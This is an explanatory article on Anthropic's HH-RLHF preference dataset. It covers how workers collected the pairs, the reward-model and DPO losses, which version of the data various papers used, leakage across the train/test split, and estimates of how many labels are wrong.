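# The Anthropic HH-RLHF dataset: its known quality problems and its reuse in alignment research

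## What the dataset contains and how it was collected

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of roughly 160,000 human judgements, each a choice between two chatbot replies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected the judgements from paid crowdworkers in 2021 and 2022. HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless", the two qualities that workers judged in separate tasks. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Anthropic wanted the data for. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected and the models Anthropic trained on it.

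Researchers outside Anthropic still use the dataset to test new training methods. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, divides 600 of its comparisons among five agents to test training without pooling their data. Training on these comparisons moves a model towards whatever the labels favour, including labels that a careful reader would reject. Some faults are obvious, and *Elephant in the Room* (2024) documents comparisons with an empty reply, two identical replies, or a toxic reply marked as preferred. Many others are harder to spot and come from how Anthropic collected the data.

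### Preference pairs and the models trained on them

Each entry in the dataset is a preference pair, made up of a prompt and two candidate replies, with the preferred reply labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a mild, paraphrased example in which a person writes that they have been struggling with sleep. The chosen reply explains that the assistant is not a clinician, suggests a regular schedule and less caffeine, and recommends seeing a professional if the trouble persists. The rejected reply tells the person to take a prescription sedative, claiming that it works for everyone.

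Prompts are often longer than this. In the pairs that Bai and colleagues used, the prompt is the whole dialogue up to that point, beginning and ending with a human message, and the two replies are alternative continuations. The label records only which reply was preferred, with no grade for either reply and no reason for the choice.

To train a model on such choices, researchers need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests that also serves to rank sports teams. Every reply A has a numerical score r(A), and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

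P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that estimates this score. (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model.) Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

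reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the same expression with σ written out, as log(1 + exp(r(bad) − r(good))).

Wrong labels also have a large effect under this formula. If a reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. If the worker had clicked the wrong button, the same scores would add about 2.13. A mislabelled pair that the model would otherwise rank correctly is therefore among the largest contributors to the sum, and training changes the model to fit it.

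Two methods account for most uses of these pairs. RLHF trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, making chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

In RLHF the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty:

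average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π is the chatbot in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Anthropic set β very low, at 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also reused the dataset at this stage, removing the replies from the pairs to get 137,000 prompts to train the chatbot on, alongside 369,000 prompts that a language model had written.

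Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the chatbot that maximises the expression above has a known form: it assigns each reply its probability under π_ref, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a normalising sum Z(x) over all possible replies. Solving that relation for the reward gives

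r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is impractical, since it runs over every reply the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, and the two replies in a pair share a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) )

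The term β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, which lets a DPO-trained chatbot also serve as a reward model. It is positive when the trained chatbot assigns a reply a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

In DPO, a pair has more influence on each update the further the model's implicit reward puts the rejected reply above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a naive version without it can cause the model to degenerate. But the weight is just as large when the model ranks the replies correctly and the label is wrong.

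The standard recipe also assumes that the reference model, π_ref, wrote the replies in the pairs. Users of HH-RLHF outside Anthropic cannot normally meet that condition, because Anthropic's internal models wrote the replies. For such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model to imitate the chosen replies and using the result as π_ref. A bad chosen reply can then do damage twice, once as a text to imitate and once as the winner of a comparison.

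### How workers produced the pairs

Workers made the judgements during live conversations with the assistant. After each message from the worker, the interface displayed two possible replies, from one model or from two different ones. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so many pairs in the dataset share their opening turns.

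Anthropic ran this procedure as two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of text, and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness task, they did red teaming, deliberately attacking the system to find its faults. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly", and at each turn they chose the more harmful reply.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) gives two reasons for this instruction. A worker who sees two replies per turn has twice as many chances to find harmful behavior, and each choice produces a pair with one reply labeled "more harmful".

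In the harmlessness comparisons, workers clicked the more harmful of two replies. A reward model for harmlessness has to give the safer reply the higher score, so Anthropic reversed the workers' choices and trained the model to predict which reply they had found less harmful. The harmless subset of HH-RLHF also reverses them, labeling the reply the worker clicked "rejected" and the other "chosen". A worker found each chosen reply less harmful than one alternative, but no worker endorsed it as a good answer.

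Helpful conversations tend to improve as they go on, because each new turn builds on the better reply. In the harmless subset, each turn builds on the worse reply, so the prompts of later pairs contain replies that earlier pairs list as rejected. Bai and colleagues came to regret this choice because it showed their models what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to handle a harmful request well. In early trials of the alternative, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and they often made errors.

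### The three tranches

Anthropic's models improved during the project, and the data falls into three tranches according to the kind of model that wrote the replies. Most replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, and a very small share came from smaller models.

| Tranche | What wrote the replies | Helpful comparisons | Harmless comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had a prompt full of model conversations in front of it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
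| Rejection-sampled | The same kind of model, with a preference model picking the best of several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF-trained models | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic collected the base tranche at the start of the project, when its only available model was one trained by what Bai and colleagues call context distillation. They prepended sample dialogues showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, recorded the model's predictions, and trained it to make the same predictions without the dialogues.

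For the rejection-sampled tranche, the system generated multiple drafts, most often 16, and a preference model trained on the base data selected which ones the worker saw. Anthropic then collected the online tranche over about five weeks, retraining its RLHF models roughly every week and giving workers the new versions.

By these counts, the helpful subset holds about 118,000 comparisons and the harmless subset about 44,000. The subsets also differ in which models wrote the replies. About 95% of the harmless comparisons come from the earliest and weakest type of model, while nearly two thirds of the helpful ones come from better models. A difference between the subsets may therefore reflect the models used as much as whether workers were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

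Humans wrote a few of the online replies. Late in the project, some workers could edit a model's reply. When they did, Anthropic stored a comparison between the edited reply and the original, assuming the edit was better, and discarded the worker's choice between the two model replies. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data.

### Choices that shaped the labels

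Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would yield about as much value for the effort as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. Ganguli and colleagues also declined to define harm, which they regarded as complex and subjective. The labels therefore reflect the personal standards of many workers, all from a narrow population. Anthropic recruited workers in the United States after spot-checks suggested that data from the general and international pool on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, was considerably worse.

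Most of the data also came from a small number of workers. When Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed these workers, kept a list of preferred ones, and added others from the freelance platform Upwork until it had a regular group of about 30. Red teaming drew on more people, but of the 324 workers whom Ganguli and colleagues describe, about 50 carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them used templates, repeatedly asking for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group. This was a sensible way to earn money because workers were paid by the task.

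Anthropic chose which workers to keep based on their writing rather than the accuracy of their labels. Its researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and they could quickly see whether a worker's dialogue was sophisticated and varied. When they later compared their own choices with the workers', they agreed only about 63% of the time.

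Quality control usually involves giving several people the same items and comparing their answers with a reference set, which Anthropic found hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. Anthropic had workers rate one another's dialogues, but agreement between writer and rater was a poor guide to quality, partly because choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. A worker could therefore get a low agreement score just for raising difficult topics.

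Factual accuracy was another weak point. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task asked workers to check specific factual claims and warned them never to reward the assistant for a falsehood, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, although the instructions described links as suspect. A chosen reply in the helpful subset may therefore only have looked more informative than the rejected one.

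The interface recorded how strongly workers preferred one reply to the other, but the released files do not include this. The instructions asked workers to press a button near the middle of the scale when the two replies were about equally good or bad. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest preference strength, which removed many of the near-ties that workers recognised. It treated the rest as binary and gave them equal weight, so a slight preference looks the same as an emphatic one. Because each label is normally one person's single choice, a user also cannot tell a pair on which 95 people in 100 would agree from one that would divide them 55 to 45.

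Label quality may have varied over time, because the pool of workers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think the quality of the pool probably improved.

### Release and intended use

When Bai and colleagues published their paper in April 2022, Anthropic had already released the helpfulness comparisons on GitHub, and they promised the harmlessness comparisons for a later date. In August 2022 Anthropic added a separate set of 38,961 red-team transcripts to the same repository. These are whole conversations, each with a rating of how well the attack succeeded. Anthropic also released the harmlessness comparisons, and the two sets of comparisons now circulate together under one name.

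Much of the datasheet that Ganguli and colleagues wrote for their red-team transcripts also applies to the harmless pairs, which come from the same kind of conversation. They intend the transcripts for research, especially research that can make models less harmful, and rule out using them to train models that produce more harmful replies. They warn of discriminatory language and of discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm, and advise users to keep within their own tolerance for such material. They also caution that the transcripts do not cover every possible harm. A filter removed text that looked like personal information, though some may remain.

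According to the datasheet, Anthropic hosts the transcripts but does not maintain them, and it has no plans to update them, whether to correct labels or delete bad entries.

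## Finding out which version of the data is in use

Papers that report results on "HH-RLHF" may have few preference pairs in common, because one may use only the harmless comparisons, another only the helpful ones, and a third a copy that someone else filtered. The choice can determine which method looks better. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the whole dataset, once with DPO and once with their own method, PRO, and scored both versions with a reward model. PRO scored higher on the harmless test prompts (62.96 to 54.43), but DPO scored higher on the helpful base prompts (50.13 to 48.51).

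### The released files

Anthropic's repository has five folders. Four of them hold preference pairs, each with a training file and a test file. Song and colleagues give the sizes:

| Folder | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| harmless-base | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| helpful-base | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| helpful-rejection-sampled | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| helpful-online | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| All four | 160,800 | 8,552 |

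The three helpful folders together have 118,263 training pairs and 6,240 test pairs. The release has no folder for the 2,000 rejection-sampled harmless comparisons that Bai and colleagues mention, so its harmless subset appears to contain only base data.

The fifth folder, red-team-attempts, holds the separate red-team transcripts. These have no alternative replies, so they can't be used in a reward-model or DPO loss without changes. If a paper says only that it used Anthropic's "red-teaming data", it probably used the transcripts if it reports about 39,000 examples, or the harmless pairs if it reports about 42,500.

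### Turning a raw record into a preference pair

A raw record has two text fields, "chosen" and "rejected", and no field for the prompt. Each field contains a full transcript, and the two transcripts normally match until the assistant's last turn.

Suppose a person asks how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. The assistant asks how old the stain is, and the person says it is from last night. One transcript ends with advice to soak the cloth in cold water and detergent, the other with advice to iron it. Extracting the pair takes four steps:

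1. Compare the transcripts from the first character and find where they diverge.
2. Go back from there to the nearest marker that opens an assistant turn. Everything up to and including that marker is the prompt, which here covers both of the person's messages and the assistant's question.
3. Take the rest of each transcript as its reply. The chosen reply is the advice about cold water, and the rejected reply is the advice about ironing.
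4. Check that both replies contain text, that they differ, and that neither contains a further turn marker.

If you skip step 2 and both replies open with the same words, such as "You could try", a script that cuts where the replies first differ will move those words into the prompt and leave two replies that start mid-sentence.

Another mistake is to cut the conversation at the first assistant turn instead of the last, which puts most of it into both "replies". This has fairly little effect on the DPO loss, because the shared text has the same probability in both replies and cancels when the loss subtracts one implicit reward from the other. It doesn't cancel in methods such as PRO that average over the length of a reply, because the two replies usually differ in length.

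The damage is worse in the fine-tuning that normally precedes DPO, where the model imitates the chosen replies. The model would learn to write the person's messages as well as its own. In the harmless subset, it would also imitate the earlier assistant turns, which are the replies workers found more harmful. *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, PyTorch's documentation for a ready-made loader, lists an option, off by default, to train on the prompt as well.

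Truncating the text can also remove the difference between the two sides of a comparison. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* truncates its text at 300 characters. This is safe if only the final replies are cut. If a script kept the first 300 characters of each full transcript, the shared prompt would often fill all 300, leaving the two sides identical.

### Pairs from the same conversation

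The four or so comparisons from one conversation are not independent, because they share a topic, a worker and much of their text. Each later prompt contains the earlier prompt plus one of the replies to it.

Counting distinct prompts doesn't reveal the overlap, because each prompt includes the conversation so far and nearly every pair therefore has a different one. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which prepared a filtered copy of the helpful data, lists 115,092 prompts for 115,396 pairs.

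A better estimate comes from the single-turn pairs, whose prompt is just the opening message. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports 49,388 such pairs. Each conversation has one opening message, so this is roughly the number of conversations. That implies 3.3 training pairs per conversation, somewhat below Anthropic's figure.

This overlap makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. The usual correction multiplies the variance of an average by

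1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 3.3 and, purely for illustration, ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.46. The 8,552 test pairs would then be worth about 5,900 independent ones.

Pairs from one conversation can also be split between the training and test sets. Suppose the first pair of a helpful conversation is in the test set and the second is in the training set. The second pair's prompt contains the reply that the worker chose in the first pair, so the training data includes the correct answer to a test pair. In the harmless subset, the prompt would contain the rejected reply instead.

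Bai and colleagues describe their standard split only as 95% training and 5% test, and do not say whether they kept all pairs from the same conversation on one side of the split. The released pairs have no conversation identifier, but a user can check by comparing their text. For each test pair, the user can search the same folder for training prompts that either begin with the test prompt followed by one of its two replies, or match an earlier part of the test prompt.

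The result should be easy to interpret. If Anthropic assigned pairs to the test set one by one, nearly every test pair from a four-pair conversation would have another pair from that conversation in the training set. The chance that the other three pairs all went to the test set too is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If Anthropic kept conversations whole, the only matches should be coincidences, such as two conversations that open with the same greeting.

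Researchers who make their own split face the same problem. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Splitting the data this way pair by pair would spread 59% of four-pair conversations across more than one part.

*Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, recommends splitting data by prompt or conversation identifier to keep related pairs together. For HH-RLHF, exact prompts won't work as identifiers because they change at every turn. Grouping pairs by their opening message works, though it merges a few unrelated conversations that start the same way.

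### Copies that other people prepared

Many users load a modified copy of the dataset instead of the raw files. In these copies, someone has already separated the prompts from the replies, and often filtered or re-split the pairs too. Two common copies come from a user called Dahoas on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

*Elephant in the Room* calls its data HH-RLHF, but the source is almost certainly Hugging Face's *rm-static*. The paper's categories add up to 76,256 pairs for the training set and 5,103 for the mixed test set, which exactly match the training and test counts on the *rm-static* card. The paper also links to *rm-static* in a footnote.

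The pair counts are also evidence of what rm-static contains. Bai and colleagues use "static" for the base and rejection-sampled tranches together. The test files of helpful-base and helpful-rejection-sampled hold 2,354 and 2,749 pairs, 5,103 in total. Their training files hold 96,256 pairs, exactly 20,000 more than rm-static's training split. According to its card, rm-static is the part of the static data for training reward models after supervised fine-tuning, so the missing 20,000 pairs probably went to fine-tuning.

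By this arithmetic, rm-static has no harmless comparisons. The counts of defective pairs in *Elephant in the Room* suggest that its mixed test set has none either, although the paper describes that set as a blend of all four types. The mixed set has 4 pairs with an empty reply and 34 with identical replies, exactly the combined totals for the two helpful files. The harmless file would have added 4 more empty replies. The paper's results for the "HH-RLHF train set" are therefore best read as findings about helpful data.

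The other Dahoas copy, full-hh-rlhf, has 112,052 training pairs and 12,451 test pairs. The total, 124,503, equals the number of helpful pairs Anthropic released across training and test, so this copy also appears to leave out the harmless subset, despite its name. Its 90/10 split differs from Anthropic's. Someone who trained on Anthropic's helpful training files and tested on this copy would probably have trained on about 95% of the test pairs.

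A third copy comes from RLHFlow, the project behind *RLHF Workflow*. It has 115,396 pairs, 2,867 fewer than the released helpful training files, because the project deleted samples it considered noisy. The torchtune loader uses an RLHFlow copy by default, so a user can get filtered data without choosing it.

### Recognising a version by its size

When a paper gives only the number of pairs, readers can often identify the version from it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports 118,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless training pairs, the full training set. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons, the size of the base tranche.

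Other counts are harder to interpret. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes samples longer than 512 tokens and keeps 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful training pairs. If it had started from all 118,263 helpful pairs, the filter would have removed 71%, which is hard to believe because *RLHF Workflow* lists average lengths of about 160 for the prompt and 82 and 74 for the two replies. If it had started from helpful-base alone, the filter would have removed 20%, close to the 16% it removed from harmless-base. The paper's "helpful" data is therefore probably just the base tranche, whose replies came from the weakest model.

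*TPMM-DPO* (2026) says it uses the helpful subset but gives the size as 169,000 pairs. That is the total for all four folders, including the test files, so either the name or the number is wrong. *Suan* (2026) selects 50,000 pairs from about 160,000. Those pairs could come from a random sample, a length limit or a selection by topic, and a reader needs the selection rule to know which.

Kumar and colleagues further filtered the 49,388 single-turn pairs. They describe the rejected reply in HH-RLHF as the less helpful one, not the less safe one. This is true of the helpful subset, but in the harmless subset the rejected reply is the one a worker found more harmful.

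| Reported pairs | Most likely version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 160,800 | All four training files | Song and colleagues |
| 169,000 | All four folders, training and test | *TPMM-DPO* |
| 115,396 | RLHFlow's filtered helpful data | *RLHF Workflow* |
| 112,052 | full-hh-rlhf, helpful data with a new split | – |
| 86,000 | Both base folders | *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
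| 76,256 | rm-static, helpful data without the online tranche | *Elephant in the Room* |
| 70,781 | Both base folders, up to 512 tokens | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* |
| 49,388 | Single-turn pairs | Kumar and colleagues |

Papers with the same training pairs may use different test pairs. *Secrets of RLHF* tests on about 1,000 of the released test pairs and uses the rest for validation. At 70% accuracy, sampling error alone is about ±2.8 percentage points on 1,000 independent pairs, compared with ±1 point on all 8,552. Song and colleagues keep the full test files but draw 280 validation samples from them, so their test set includes pairs they also used during development.

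### Empty and identical replies

Some pairs are defective regardless of their labels. *Elephant in the Room* reports that 54 of the 76,256 training pairs in rm-static have an empty reply and 548 have two identical replies, together 0.8%.

In the test files, most of the identical pairs are in the rejection-sampled tranche, which has 32 among its 2,749 pairs. Helpful-base and helpful-online have 2 each, and harmless-base has none. A plausible reason is that a preference model picked the replies in the rejection-sampled tranche from several drafts, and the top drafts for a simple message may well be the same text.

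Song and colleagues found far fewer. They kept only pairs with the same context and different replies, which removed just 7 of the 160,800 training pairs. The two papers must have used different tests for "identical". Many of the replies may differ only in spaces or line breaks, which an exact comparison treats as a difference. Counting once on the raw text and once after stripping surplus whitespace would show whether this explains the gap.

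An identical pair does little harm in training. A reward model gives both replies the same score, so the loss is always log 2, about 0.69, and the pair contributes no gradient. The same is true of DPO. In testing, however, a common rule counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reply scores strictly higher. Every identical pair then counts as an error, which limits accuracy on the rejection-sampled test file to 98.8%.

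An empty chosen reply teaches a DPO-trained chatbot to end its turn without writing anything, and an empty rejected reply makes almost any text look good by comparison. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* discards identical pairs and any pair with a text under 20 characters. If that limit applies to the replies, it also removes good short answers, such as "yes" or "no".

### What a paper should state about its version

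A reader can reconstruct the data if the paper gives these details:

- the exact repository and revision, and whether it is Anthropic's release or someone else's copy
- the folders used, with the number of training, validation and test pairs from each after all filtering
- every filter and its threshold, and the random seed if the authors took a sample
- how the authors separated prompts from replies, and which end of a long text they cut
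- whether they used the released split, and whether any conversation has pairs on both sides
- what they did with empty and identical replies, and how they scored ties

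## Estimating how many preference labels are wrong

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 39%. The estimates vary mostly because they count different things, and a person or a model can disagree with a label that isn't wrong.

Some labels are plainly wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which someone asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The chosen reply suggests letting the dog tell them what it needs, while the rejected reply recommends a large dog bed and some toys.

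Other pairs are ambiguous. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for, so either label is defensible.

A label can also reflect a rater's taste. If one reply to a traveller suggests shopping and the other suggests the zoo, two careful raters may firmly disagree about which is better. Reversing that label would only replace one person's preference with another's.

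One worker's choice isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies, so every estimate is based on how often a second opinion differs from the label.

### Agreement between people

Anthropic's own researchers made the earliest check of the labels. Bai and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with the workers 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Turning this into an error rate takes some assumptions. Suppose every pair has one right answer, the workers find it with probability w, and the researchers find it with probability s, independently of the workers. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

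agreement = w·s + (1 − w)(1 − s)

If the researchers and workers are equally accurate, each right with probability w, then their 63% agreement rate means w² + (1 − w)² = 0.63. This gives w = 0.755, so about 24.5% of the workers' labels are wrong. If the researchers are always right, 37% of the workers' labels are wrong. If the researchers are right 90% of the time, the workers' error rate is about 34%.

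For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among the people who labelled training data for OpenAI. If these labellers were all equally accurate, that implies an error rate of about 16%.

The formula assumes that workers and researchers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If both believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they agree on the wrong label. Such shared mistakes raise agreement, so the true error rate would be higher than the formula gives.

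The assumption that every pair has a right answer matters even more. Raters who never made a mistake on a clear pair and guessed on ambiguous ones would agree on all the clear pairs and about half the ambiguous ones. Their agreement rate would be 63% if 74% of the pairs were ambiguous, yet no label would be wrong. The agreement rate alone is therefore compatible with no errors or with errors in more than a third of the labels. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and a check on 300 pairs, for example, would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

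### Reward models trained on the same labels

The rest of the dataset can also supply a second opinion. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF training pairs, shuffling the order for each model, and then scored every pair with all ten. For each pair they computed

mean score difference = (1/10) · Σ [r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)]

where r_m is the score from model m and the sum runs over the ten models. A positive value means that the models, on average, rank the replies as the label does. About 25% of the training pairs came out below zero, even though the models had trained on those very labels.

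The running-routine pair scored 0.0027, almost exactly a tie. A pair about studying efficiently for a test scored −5.86, because the chosen reply only says the question is tough while the rejected reply offers several strategies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of −5.86 corresponds to a 0.3% chance that the chosen reply is preferred. At the high end, a pair in which the chosen reply refuses to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16.

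To check the scores, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by mean score difference, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the pairs near zero and 95.6% of the highest group. The score is therefore useful for ranking pairs by how doubtful their labels are.

It is less useful for counting errors, because the share of training pairs below zero is just the share that the averaged model gets wrong on its own training data. Longer training would shrink the 25% by letting the models memorise more of the odd labels, and weaker models would probably raise it, but neither would change the number of bad labels.

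A second experiment estimates how much of the data near the cut-off at zero is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues again ordered the training data by mean score difference, divided it into ten equal parts, and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation pairs, models trained on the lowest two parts did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. They therefore class roughly a fifth of the data as incorrect and another fifth as ambiguous.

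A result worse than guessing means that the lowest fifth contradicts the rest of the dataset, but a minority of workers with consistent preferences of their own would produce the same result. The method also misses mistakes that most workers made. If they usually preferred replies with dead links, all ten models would learn that preference and agree with those labels.

### Judges trained on other data

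To check the labels against a source outside the dataset, Yeh and colleagues formed a committee of eight of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Each model voted for the reply it scored higher.

| Models that preferred the chosen reply | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
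| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows cover the pairs on which most of the committee voted against the label. A four-to-four tie counts as agreement with the label. These pairs make up 25.8% of the dataset, 21.0% of the helpful subset and 39.0% of the harmless subset.

If eight models voted at random, three or fewer would agree with the label 36% of the time, so a pair with one to three votes could easily be a toss-up. There is only a 0.4% chance that none would agree. Real models tend to make similar judgments, so they are unanimous more often than random voters would be, but the 7.1% of pairs with no votes are much stronger candidates for error than those with one to three.

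*Elephant in the Room* used GPT-4 as the outside judge. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair four times, and a verdict needed at least three matching answers. The paper defines both "same" and "opposite" as GPT-4 picking the chosen reply. This is a misprint, and "opposite" must mean that GPT-4 picked the rejected reply.

| Data | Pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the label | GPT-4 preferred the rejected reply | No usable verdict |
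|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (rm-static) | 76,256 | 67.8% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Helpful base, test | 2,341 | 72.9% | 23.0% | 4.1% |
| Helpful rejection-sampled, test | 2,746 | 64.2% | 30.1% | 5.6% |
| Helpful online, test | 1,134 | 51.5% | 42.2% | 6.3% |
| Harmless base, test | 2,307 | 34.6% | 21.0% | 44.3% |

In the helpful test files, GPT-4 disagreed with more labels as the models that wrote the replies improved. When it preferred one reply in an online pair, its choice matched the worker's only 55% of the time, about the same as on the pairs that Wang and colleagues' ensemble scored near zero. This is most likely because two replies from a better model are often close in quality. The newest tranche may therefore not have the cleanest labels, even though it has the best replies.

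In the harmless file, the paper's toxicity check set aside most of the pairs that lack a usable verdict. The 21.0% for that file is not comparable with the helpful figures because so many pairs are undecided.

The prompt used in *Elephant in the Room* has two weaknesses. It always presented the chosen reply as "Response 1" and the rejected reply as "Response 2". If GPT-4 tends to favor one position, asking it four times in the same order can't cancel that bias, and the direction of any such bias is unknown. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas workers in the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply.

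The paper's mixed test set appears, from its counts, to be the two older helpful files combined. If so, GPT-4 labelled the same pairs twice, disagreeing with 1,366 of the existing labels in the separate files and 1,376 in the mixed set. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a consistent bias in GPT-4's judgments would also give similar totals.

The paper also counts pairs on which GPT-4 split its four answers evenly, which made up only 3.1% of the training set. This figure greatly understates how many pairs are ambiguous, because a model that leans slightly towards one reply can give the same answer four times even when people would be divided.

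### What people made of the disputed pairs

Yeh and colleagues then drew 40 pairs from each row of the committee's table, half from the helpful subset and half from the harmless subset. Three human annotators judged each pair, which produced 480 annotations. Annotators could say that one reply was better, that both were good or that both were bad, and they explained their answers. As in Anthropic's original task, they had no strict definition of "better".

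The more models on the committee agreed with a label, the more often the annotators did too. In each of the four groups, all three annotators gave different answers on fewer than 10% of the pairs. Agreement among the annotators was still only fair to moderate by Fleiss's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance.

Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the annotators' notes. They counted these sources separately in three groups: labels that all eight models and most annotators contradicted, pairs in which most annotators found both replies bad, and pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

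| Source | Label opposed by models and annotators | Both replies bad | Annotators divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong or irrelevant content in both replies | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one mislabelled pair, a person who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other activities. The chosen reply suggests board games again, and the rejected one lists dancing, cooking together and hiking.

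Some annotators disagreed because they used different criteria. For example, some preferred a direct answer, while others preferred a reply that asked a follow-up question first. Annotators with different thresholds saw the same strengths and faults but disagreed about how much they mattered. If two replies both gave poor advice on keeping cool, one annotator might call both bad while another might prefer the better-worded one. Together with subjective requests, these differences account for 94% of the cases that divided the annotators, and hardly any of those cases were simple mistakes.

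The 64% figure covers only labels that the whole committee and most of the annotators opposed. The percentages in that column fit only one sample size, 33 pairs, of which 21 were plain mislabelling. Those 21 would be about half of the 40 pairs sampled from the committee's "none" row. That row holds 7.1% of the dataset, so its plain mislabelling would amount to roughly 3% to 5% of all labels, allowing for sampling error. The total must be higher, because pairs with a few votes in their favour can also have wrong labels.

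Yeh and colleagues later describe the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in the unanimously disputed group. Their table doesn't measure that share, and papers that cite the figure this way repeat the error.

The annotations also help explain the committee's 39.0% for harmless pairs. In the two middle rows, annotators judged both replies to be bad in a significant share of the harmless pairs. A reward model can't mark both replies as bad. It must score one higher, so its vote on such a pair is weak evidence of whether the worker made a mistake.

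### Estimates based on single replies

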